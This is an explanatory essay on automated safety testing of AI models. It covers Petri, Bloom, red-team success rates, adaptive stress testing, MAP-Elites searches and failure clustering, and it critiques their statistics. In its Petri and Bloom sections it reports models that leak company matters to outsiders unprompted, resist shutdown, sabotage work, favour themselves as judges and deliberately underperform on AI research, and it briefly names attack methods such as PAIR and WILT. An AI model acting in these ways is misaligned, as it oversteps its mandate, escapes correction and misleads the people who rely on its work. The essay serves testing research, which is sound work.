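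None of these scores is a failure rate. Suppose 10 of 111 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive, and on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 1 it scores 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.09. Adding 100 seeds about something else lowers the average to 0.05, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could elicit a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores only to compare models.

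Even comparisons depend on the judge. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient than the other judges towards three OpenAI models, including itself, and o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and to underrate worrying transcripts. Anthropic advises users to check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves. Some judges also refuse to score harmful material. In version 3.0.6, Meridian Labs changed Petri to record a missing score in such cases instead of crashing. The refused transcripts are probably among the worst, so leaving them out of an average will tend to make the tested model look better than it is.

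The auditor can also spoil a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in that role, confused itself with the target about 10% of the time. Auditors in general also don't write much like people; in Anthropic's comparison with real chats, their messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Such clues help a model recognise a test, so Petri 2.0 added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised the seeds. Together, the two changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%.

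After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this did not necessarily mean they behaved better. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. Petri 3.0 approaches realism differently, with an add-on called Dish that can test a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

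Petri is perhaps most useful for working out what triggers a failure. In some of Anthropic's transcripts, a model acting as an agent inside a fictional company reported the company to outsiders. The researchers read transcripts from one model, guessed at four possible causes, and varied each in turn across several models. Models reported more often when they were acting independently and when the company's leaders were implicated. Some still reported when the supposed crime was dumping clean water into the ocean and the scenario described the water as safe. This suggests the models were partly playing a role in a familiar kind of story, and a developer who had only the overall reporting rate would probably have missed this.

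*Propensity Inference* (2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, in response to criticism that such research is anecdotal and lacks control conditions. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, varied 12 features of the situation across 11 test environments, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models to estimate the effect of each feature.

### Bloom

Bloom measures one behaviour, whereas Petri explores many. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to find a behaviour and then Bloom to see how widespread it is. The user gives Bloom a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. A model interprets the description and works out how the behaviour might appear. It then writes varied scenarios that could elicit the behaviour, and an agent plays through each one with the target model, simulating the user and any tools.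 Each conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turn limit is reached. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate. It is closer to a failure rate, with the scenario writer's output as the query distribution. It differs from an elicitation probability, which is defined for one fixed query.

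The team tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as a neutral judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour for each model. Even if none of the 300 conversations scored high, the true rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 1%, so with this many conversations Bloom measures fairly common reactions to unusual situations.

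In Bloom's own summaries of separate sets of 50 conversations with unmodified Claude models, the rate of inappropriate emotional bonding was 40% and the rate of deliberately poor work on AI research was 14%. The 95% interval on the 14% runs from about 6% to 27%. A model wrote the research scenarios to tempt Claude into doing poor work, so the 14% does not estimate how often Claude does this on research tasks in general.

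Gupta and colleagues checked their judges against people more directly than Anthropic did for Petri. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of various models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 is an identical order), followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus's scores matched the human scores best at the two ends of the scale, which matters most when a threshold decides what counts as a failure. This is decent evidence for using a judge to compare fairly common behaviours, but much weaker evidence for using one on rare behaviours. The team deliberately chose transcripts from across the range of scores, and 40 transcripts are too few to show whether a judge wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000.

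The choice of agent matters at least as much. With most agents, the gap between the ordinary model and one instructed to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation was about 6 points, but with GPT-5 it was 1 point. The team also varied the settings in a test of self-favouring by four Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate under almost all settings, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the testing model did. In a test with planted failures, Bloom separated nine of ten altered models from their originals. In the tenth case, the original already had the trait.

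### A catalogue of strange answers

In Transluce's most recent work, which returns to single prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues searched six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) for harmful or strange answers. One of their two methods uses access to the model to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other writes and tests prompts in bulk. The researchers grouped similar successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns and published over 175,000 transcripts.

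Many of the prompts look like things people might really write. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user whose medical bills were ruining his family that he should end his life, then gave a crisis line and advised him not to act on such thoughts.

For each pattern, the researchers drew many new answers and counted how often the behaviour came back. They needed new answers because a prompt collected after one failure may have been unlucky, and counting that failure would inflate its rate. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. These are elicitation probabilities for prompts selected by a search, and nobody knows how often users send similar ones. One of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, also judged all six. Given the leniency that Anthropic saw in GPT-5, a second judge should check Gemma's own results.

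This kind of search works only if some queries are riskier than others. It could find a failing query in the trigger deployment, but it would not help in the uniform deployment, where every query is equally risky.

### What a success rate means

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or scenarios for which the attacker made the model fail. This rate depends on both the attacker and the model. For example, if each attempt at a request has a 2% chance of working and attempts are independent, the success rate is 2% with one attempt per request and 87% with a hundred.

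*BLOOM-WILT*, a project that extends Bloom with stronger search methods, tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, would encourage self-harm when faced with several kinds of attacker. Each attacker used the same 100 scenarios. The scores below are the judge's average ratings, as percentages of the maximum. All the attackers used the same amount of compute except the first, which used less.

| Method | Average score |
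|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Searching for text to append to each message (BEAST) | 31.7% |
| The same, with insertions and deletions (FLRT) | 33.5% |
| Best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Revising the strategy after seeing earlier scores (G-PAIR) | 66.2% |
| G-PAIR, plus altered sampling of the model's answers (WILT) | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. Trying again doubled the score and beat two methods from the adversarial-attack literature, although the researchers had adapted those methods to a task they weren't designed for. Anyone who reports such a score should also name the attacker, the judge and the budget. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the documentation of a smaller auditing tool, makes a similar recommendation. It also warns against automatically using the strongest auditor, because one that breaks every model can't show which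 models are safer.

A red team's success rate doesn't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Suppose a red team gets a dangerous dose from the assistant 100% of the time by including a phrase from an old prescription form, and the assistant receives a million real queries a day. If the phrase occurs in 1 of every 100 real queries, the assistant gives 10,000 dangerous doses a day. If it occurs in 1 of every 10 million, the assistant gives about one every ten days.

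A failed search is even harder to interpret. The 3/n rule requires independent queries from the distribution of interest, so 5,000 failed attacks chosen by an attacker don't show that the failure rate is below 0.06%. If all 5,000 were about adults, they provide almost no evidence about children's doses, however ingenious they were. Even if the attacker doesn't adapt between attempts, the bound doesn't apply to other attackers or to ordinary users. *BLOOM-WILT* similarly points out that auditing agents can't test a scenario they fail to imagine.

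### Do optimisers find the failures that matter?

Some researchers doubt that optimised attacks are worth studying. According to *BLOOM-WILT*, these attacks often find "inputs no user would type" or answers that the model would almost never give. A developer who repairs these may spend time on failures that will never happen. The search may also miss common failures, because it moves towards whatever raises its score fastest and may never try the ordinary queries where the model goes wrong.

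Jones and colleagues avoid both problems by dropping the search. They sample test queries from the distribution they assume for deployment, so a failure counts in proportion to how often it would come up. Another response is to keep the search but penalise unlikely inputs. Transluce has trained agents to write realistic prompts and uses them to put a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

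The objection is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because people who misuse models also optimise their prompts. Someone who wants help with a weapon will reword a refused request and copy prompts that worked for others. They may type inputs that no ordinary user would, so the relevant query distribution is the attacker's, and random samples of ordinary queries can be misleading. Jones and colleagues assume in their misuse tests that attackers don't adapt, so a forecast based on those tests could be far too low if attackers do.

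This reply works only if the red team resembles the attackers it stands in for. Gradient-guided search is a realistic threat to a model whose weights are public, but less so to one available only through a company's website. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and a real attacker on a hosted model could be blocked too. An attack that needs 10,000 attempts is therefore much more worrying for a model that attackers can run on their own computers.

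The reply also doesn't apply to accidental failures. A nurse who asks a model for a dose isn't trying to get a wrong one, and her chance of getting one depends on which queries nurses send.

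## Searching for likely failures and for many kinds of failure

An adversarial search can favour failures that are likely in ordinary use if its score rewards likely inputs as well as failures. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, does this. Plain adversarial search tends to return many versions of one kind of failure. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the worst example it finds of each of many kinds of failure.

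### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers use adaptive stress testing on systems that act over many steps in a simulator, such as a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian. At each step, an adversary, usually a reinforcement-learning program, picks a disturbance, which in this example consists of the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. A probability model gives the chance of each disturbance in the current situation. The car then responds, and the process repeats until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.

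Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, build the adversary's reward from three parts:

- a large fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing
- at each earlier step, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so improbable disturbances reduce the adversary's total more. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest total is the most probable run that ends in a failure.

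Suppose only two conversations with the dosing assistant lead to a dangerous dose. In one, the user makes an odd request and then types a strange string of characters. In the other, a parent asks about a child's painkiller and gives the child's weight in pounds without stating the unit, and the assistant assumes kilograms.

| | Strange string | Weight in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of first message | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
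| Probability of second message | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability of the conversation | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Dose relative to the safe maximum | 50 times | 2.2 times |
| Sum of the (natural) logarithms | −27.6 | −9.2 |
| Total with a failure bonus of 100 | 72.4 | 90.8 |

A search that maximises the dose returns the strange string. Adaptive stress testing returns the weight in pounds, which is much more likely to come up and is easy to fix. If the bonus for failure were only 5, however, the pounds conversation would score −4.2, while a harmless conversation with a probability of 1 in 10 and a miss distance of 1 would score −3.3. The adversary would then score higher by causing no failure.

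The fixed bonus also ignores severity, since both overdoses earn the same 100, unless the tester builds severity into the failure event.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. A search gives this limit only if it finds the true maximum, and they warn that it can get stuck at a local maximum. The limit applies to each failing sequence separately, so it doesn't cap the overall failure rate.

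### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time.

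The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the adversary then steered the aircraft towards one, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

The most important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed all three to keep the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults, but not that it finds faults experts would miss.

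Many of the other near collisions needed very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring against the instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues think some of these are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early warnings that real pilots get. The search can rank failures only as accurately as the probability model describes real behaviour.

The team also ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, side by side with the same random seeds, and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other didn't. Across 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which TCAS failed. An AI developer could use the same method to look for failures that an update has introduced.

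### Likely prompts for language models

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models. Their attacker continues a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target model replies. The attacker's reward is higher if a safety classifier rates the reply, or the exchange as a whole, as unsafe. It also includes

γ × log p(a | s) / length of a,

where a is the attacker's text, s is the conversation so far, p is the probability that the target model would itself write that text, and γ sets the weight on likelihood. Against Llama-3.1 8B, the paper reports a success rate 5.1 times that of earlier methods, with inputs 2.1 times as likely. Training the attacker for unsafe replies alone made its prompts less likely, so the likelihood term is needed.

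Prompts that the target model is likely to write are not always ones that users are likely to send. Dividing by length also stops the search from looking for the most probable prompt. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a ten-token prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a fifty-token prompt 10⁻⁵⁰, yet both get the same likelihood reward. The success rates may also be inflated, because the same classifier was used to train the attacker and score the results. The target models had no safety tuning, so the results are a poor guide to how well the method works on finished assistants.

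### Learning from weaker versions

If a test gives only pass or fail, and not how close a run came to failing, a search has almost nothing to learn from until the first failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by learning from weaker versions of the agent they wanted to test.

An agent fails often early in training, so one method uses records of its training runs to teach a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the finished agent, the method draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. All the test cases come from the ordinary distribution, so the search can't return inputs that never occur there.

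They tested this on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, with five trained agents for each. The median number of runs needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The reported median savings in runs were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The humanoid saving in computing time was 61-fold, because training the predictor took 70 minutes.

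The predictor reduced the number of runs by a smaller factor when the researchers used it to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to account for failures wherever they occur. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. The reduction for the car was 14-fold.

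The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The predictor can greatly overestimate how often the strong agent fails and still be useful, as long as it ranks situations correctly. It won't help find failures that only the strong agent has. For example, an early version of the dosing assistant might refuse to interpret doctors' shorthand, while a later one interprets it and sometimes gets it wrong. A predictor trained on the early version would rate shorthand as safe, so the search would avoid it.

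Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their evidence for the assumption comes from two simulated tasks. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst takes twice as many tests as random testing alone. They also reran the cases that had caused failures in training. One of the five humanoid agents passed all of them but still failed on other cases, so fixing known failures doesn't necessarily remove the underlying weakness.

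### Quality-diversity search

All these searches can find the same kind of failure repeatedly. MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity method, addresses this by keeping the best example it finds of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the method for problems such as robot design, where an engineer might want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight.

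A tester of the dosing assistant could choose two features of a query, the patient's age and the number of drugs involved. With five age bands and four bands for the number of drugs, she gets a grid of 20 cells. The search then works like this:

1. Write some random queries, score each by the dose the assistant gives relative to the safe maximum, and place it in its cell. If several land in one cell, keep the one with the highest score.
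2. Pick a filled cell at random and alter its query, for example by changing the drug or the patient's age.
3. Score the altered query and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the query already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

An ordinary search might return twenty versions of a 50-fold overdose in adults who take several drugs. MAP-Elites also keeps a threefold overdose in a toddler who takes one drug, because the two queries are in different cells and are never compared. Altering a query can also produce one that belongs in a different cell, so progress on one kind of failure can help with another.

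### The "Manifold of Failure" study

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to map failures of three language models. They used a grid of 625 cells, with 25 bands on each of two axes. One axis was how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor. The other was how much authority the user claims, up to that of an administrator or expert. The search started from 100 prompts and made 15,000 alterations for each model. Half moved a prompt along one of the axes, and the rest included paraphrases and combinations of two prompts.

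Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each answer on ten categories of harm, such as violence, fraud and malware. For each category, they voted safe or unsafe and gave a confidence score. The researchers combined the votes and confidence scores into one number between 0 and 1 per category, and took the highest of the ten as the answer's "Alignment Deviation". A cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5.

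| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63.0% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
| Cells with a failure | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Coverage measures how widely the prompts spread over the grid, whether or not they cause harm. The paper's abstract gives it as "up to 63%", which is the figure for Llama-3-8B, but coverage was higher for GPT-5-Mini, the only model with no failures.

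Munshi and colleagues interpret GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.50 as a sign of strong alignment, but the exact value may come from the scoring. Their settings weight the votes and confidence scores equally, so if the final score is a simple average of the two, an answer that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.50. GPT-5-Mini seems much safer than the other two models on these prompts, but its average of 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were close to harmful.

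The study also compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising a prompt in light of the answers. With the same number of queries, PAIR found 291 failing cells for Llama-3-8B and 73 for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 370 and 146 for MAP-Elites. Random prompts found 30 and 3. This suggests that MAP-Elites finds a wider spread of failures, although PAIR wasn't designed to fill this grid. The comparison contains at least one error, because it reports 173 failing cells for the gradient-guided method GCG on Llama-3-8B but coverage of 7.2%, which is only 45 cells.

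The stored scores are probably too high as well. The models sampled their answers at random, and the algorithm scores each new prompt once and keeps the highest score in each cell. A prompt that rarely causes a failure can therefore stay in its cell because of one unlucky answer.

### What the grid can hide

The tester chooses the axes before she knows how the model fails. If the dosing assistant doesn't account for kidney disease, a grid of age and number of drugs has no separate cell for that failure. The search may find it by chance, but will discard it if the same cell already holds a larger overdose with another cause.

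This affects the *Manifold of Failure* results too. The type of harm isn't an axis, and each cell keeps only its highest-scoring prompt. Llama-3-8B's 370 failing cells could therefore be 370 ways of asking for similar things, and they may have only a few causes. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions in different cells usually have a lot in common, even when their behaviour is spread across the whole grid. With language models, one successful template might likewise fill many cells after small changes to the user's job title.

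The coverage figure also depends on the size of the cells. The same 15,000 prompts might easily fill every cell of a 5 × 5 grid but could fill at most 24% of a 250 × 250 grid, even though the search is no worse.

An empty cell may be impossible to fill, or the search may have failed to fill it. For such cases, Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing when further samples no longer raise coverage much. That rule could have stopped the search on GPT-OSS-20B too early, because MAP-Elites levelled off early and finished at 36% coverage, while PAIR filled 63% of the same grid. Coverage can also vary a lot between runs. In a smaller test of Llama 4 Maverick, it averaged 24% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

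Even a full grid doesn't show how often users will encounter a failure. Suppose the grid has 20 cells, 95% of the dosing assistant's real queries fall into the one for adults who take one drug, and the search finds failures in each of the other 19. Those 19 cells make up 95% of the grid but receive only 5% of the queries. Most of those queries may also be safe, since a single failure is enough to mark a cell as failing.

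To get an overall failure rate from the grid, the tester needs the share of real queries that falls into each cell, w, and the failure rate among random queries from that cell, r. The overall rate is the sum of w × r over all cells. The search provides neither number, so she has to sort a sample of real traffic into the cells and test random queries from each.

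## Grouping failures by clustering

MAP-Elites requires the tester to choose the kinds of failure before the search begins. With clustering, she collects failures first, by sampling, red-teaming or search, and a program then groups those that look alike. If she has 1,000 dangerous answers from the dosing assistant, she can turn them into a list of failure modes in four steps:

1. Represent each case as a vector (a list of numbers). This usually takes an *embedding model*, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
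2. Run a clustering algorithm to find groups of vectors that lie close together.
3. Read some cases from each group, or have a language model read them, and write a description such as "the user gives a child's weight in pounds".
4. Collect fresh cases that fit the description and check whether the assistant fails on them unusually often.

### Slice discovery and Domino

Much of this procedure comes from research on classifiers, particularly image classifiers. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who could die if the diagnosis is missed. Hospital data may not record who has a drain, so a developer can't simply compute the accuracy for each group. *Slice discovery* is the task of finding such groups without labels for them.

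Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, defined the problem formally. They assume that the data contain hidden slices, each of which an expert would recognise as a meaningful group. A classifier underperforms on a slice S if

average score inside S < average score outside S − ε,

where ε is a margin that depends on the application. A slice discovery method takes the classifier and a labelled dataset, and returns several functions, each of which marks some of the cases. It succeeds if, for every slice S on which the classifier underperforms, one of the functions ψ satisfies

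P(case is in S | ψ marks the case) > β

for a chosen threshold β. This condition concerns only precision. A function that marks ten X-rays without drains can succeed even if the slice contains thousands.

Their own method, Domino, uses an embedding model trained on inputs paired with text, so that an X-ray and a phrase describing it get similar vectors. It then fits an *error-aware mixture model*, which assumes that each case comes from one of several hidden groups. Group j has a share wⱼ of the cases, a bell-shaped distribution pⱼ(z) over embeddings z, and its own probabilities for the true label y and the predicted label ŷ. The fit maximises the sum, over all cases, of

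log Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(z) · [pⱼ(y) · pⱼ(ŷ)]^γ.

With γ set to 0, Domino would group X-rays only by resemblance. A larger γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same mistake, such as calling a collapsed lung normal, but those groups may be harder to describe. Finally, Domino uses the text half of the embedding model to find a phrase that fits each group.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and at least one known slice. They created the slices by making a subclass rare, by correlating the label with some other feature, or by adding wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the settings. The "rare" subclasses made up 1% to 10% of their classes, so the results are weak evidence of how well Domino would find failures that occur once in 100,000 uses.

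### When a coherent cluster misleads

People also have to draw correct conclusions from the clusters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. They took 20 slices each from Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, and made 20 more from randomly chosen misclassified images. Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices and described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza".

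The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, of 20 |
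|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The photographs used to check each description came from the same test set as the slices, so some may have been in the slice that the description was based on. If so, these figures are a little too favourable.

Descriptions that fitted their slice well were no more likely to be correct. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

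A description can fit every failure in a cluster and still be false, because what the failures share may be just as common among successes. Suppose a cluster contains 20 dangerous answers, all about ibuprofen for children, but the assistant has answered 200,000 such questions. It then fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. If that is also its overall failure rate, "The assistant does badly on ibuprofen for children" is false, although it fits all 20 cases. Johnson and colleagues suspect that slice discovery methods encourage this mistake because they look for groups with many errors, and so may select a group's failures without its successes.

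### Testing a description on fresh cases

To test a description, the tester needs the failure rate among all queries that fit it. She should write the description precisely enough for someone else to apply, draw new queries that fit it from the query distribution, and compare their failure rate with the rate among queries that don't fit.

Requiring a gap of 20 percentage points doesn't work for rare failures. If the assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 queries overall and 1 in 1,000 of those that fit a description, the description is valuable, but the gap is only 0.09 percentage points. Testing for a ratio makes more sense. Among 5,000 fresh matching queries, the tester should expect five failures if the failure rate is ten times the overall rate, and half a failure if it equals the overall rate. If she accepts the description when at least three queries fail, she will accept a true description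 88% of the time and a false one 1.4% of the time.

With many clusters, some false descriptions will pass by luck. If she tests 25 false descriptions this way, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%, so she should use new queries to retest any description that passes. She should also have a person confirm the failures, to remove the judge's false alarms.

### ProbeLLM

Grouping a language model's failures is harder than grouping a classifier's, because a language model can get the same question wrong in several ways. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for failures with a clustering method designed to account for both how the model fails and what the question is about.

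The search starts from benchmark questions and builds a tree. Each node holds a question, its correct answer, the target model's answer and a verdict. A language model writes new questions in one of two ways. *Macro* steps look for topics unlike those already covered, while *Micro* steps vary an existing question, for instance by swapping a name or a quantity. The question writer can run code and search the web to check the correct answers. To decide where to search next, the program picks the branch with the highest value of

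p̂ + β √(ln N / n),

where p̂ is the share of new questions from that branch that the target model got wrong, n is the number of times the program has tried the branch, and N is the number of times it has tried the parent node. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures. The second favours branches with few attempts, and β sets its weight. The same rule chooses between Macro and Micro.

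In the next stage, clustering, a language model first compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. The program then embeds the question together with this description, because embedding the questions alone would mostly group them by subject. For example, the assistant might misplace a decimal point in one question about paracetamol for a child and apply the adult maximum in another. The questions look alike, but the error descriptions move their vectors apart. The question still affects the vector, though, and some clusters seem to be topics. One for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a particular kind of spectroscopy.

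The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and labels cases outside them as noise. A language model then describes each cluster from a few failures at its centre and several at its edge. The program pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For example, a failure on "a child who weighs 44 pounds" paired with a success on "a child who weighs 20 kilograms" suggests that the unit caused the failure. Without the success, the language model might describe the cluster as failures on children's doses in general. The pairs make an overly broad description less likely, but a few pairs can't show how often the target model fails on questions that fit the description.

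The researchers tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. On four of these models, they compared failures on the existing benchmarks, which formed 2 to 6 clusters per model, with ProbeLLM's failures, which formed 10 to 19 clusters, most of them much smaller. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds more failure modes and distinguishes them more finely. The search method may create part of this difference, because a Micro step writes questions that resemble an earlier one, and several variants of one failure can form their own cluster. The size of a cluster also depends on where the search concentrated, so it doesn't show how common the failure is among users.

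Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which the paper interprets as more diverse failures. But every model received the same number of questions, so a weaker model had more failures to cluster and would probably have had more clusters even if its failures were no more diverse.

Five annotators checked ProbeLLM's clusters and descriptions. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 on average for being faithful to the cases, specific and useful. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent. But in Johnson and colleagues' study, coherence did not predict whether a description was true, so ProbeLLM's descriptions still need to be tested on new questions.

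### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

A language model can also sort failures by reading them, without vectors or distances. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In the first, an analyst model receives a wrong answer, the question, a reference answer if one exists, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each item, and gives the first major error a short label, because later errors often follow from it.

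In the second stage, a language model reads the labels in batches of 500. It drafts at most 25 categories from the first batch, revises them as it reads further batches, and reviews the final list. It then assigns every label to a category. The process can repeat within each category to produce subcategories.

The researchers applied this method, ErrorMap, to results from 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of the failures, roughly 7,000, and obtained a list of 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. The most common category was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required. They say this second category has rarely been discussed.

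On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning or specialist questions, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Many were miscalculations, omissions or miscounts. A developer who saw only the low scores might have worked on improving the model's reasoning and left those errors unfixed.

The list covers 95.2% of the sampled failures. To check the assignments, a second model chose between each failure's assigned category and another picked at random, and it preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because the random category is usually very different, so it can't show whether the method reliably separates similar categories such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning". More convincingly, ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark MMLU-Pro was similar to one that the benchmark's creators had made by hand.

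The method is much less suitable for finding rare dangers. Under its instructions, categories should name a general skill, so "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" should become "Factual Error". An unsafe dose for a mixture of anaesthetics would probably be grouped with thousands of harmless factual errors or miscalculations, and the category would not mention the mixture, which the developer needs to know about. The instructions also let the model ignore ambiguous cases, and ErrorAtlas leaves out rare categories. The failures excluded in these ways are among the roughly 340 that the 17 categories don't cover.

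### FailureScope

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which models get them wrong. If the same models fail on two questions, the questions may require the same ability, even if one is about code and the other about biology.

Saban collected results from 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each question's vector consisted mainly of its 18 pass-or-fail results, plus a text embedding with a small weight. Clustering the vectors with HDBSCAN and then splitting the largest cluster produced 25 clusters, with 3.0% of the questions labelled as noise and an average *silhouette* of 0.119.

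The silhouette measures how well separated clusters are. For each case, let a be its average distance to the other cases in its cluster, and b its average distance to the cases in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A silhouette near 1 means the case is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value suggests it belongs in another cluster. A case with a silhouette of 0.119 is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. With an average that low, the clusters must overlap considerably, and many questions could have been assigned to a different cluster. The labels also fit poorly. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled questions matched their cluster's label. The share was 93% for arithmetic clusters but 30% for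 the pieces of the largest cluster.

Saban defends the low silhouette with a permutation test. In each of 1,000 rounds, Saban kept the cluster assignments fixed and shuffled each model's results among the questions. This preserved the model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail on the same questions. The average silhouette after shuffling was −0.085, and no round reached the 0.140 that Saban obtained when rerunning the original clustering for this test.

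This test is weaker than it seems because the algorithm chose the clusters to fit the original results, so they would almost inevitably fit shuffled results worse. Even clusters found in pure noise would usually pass. A fair test would rerun the clustering on each shuffled dataset, but Saban decided that would take too much computing.

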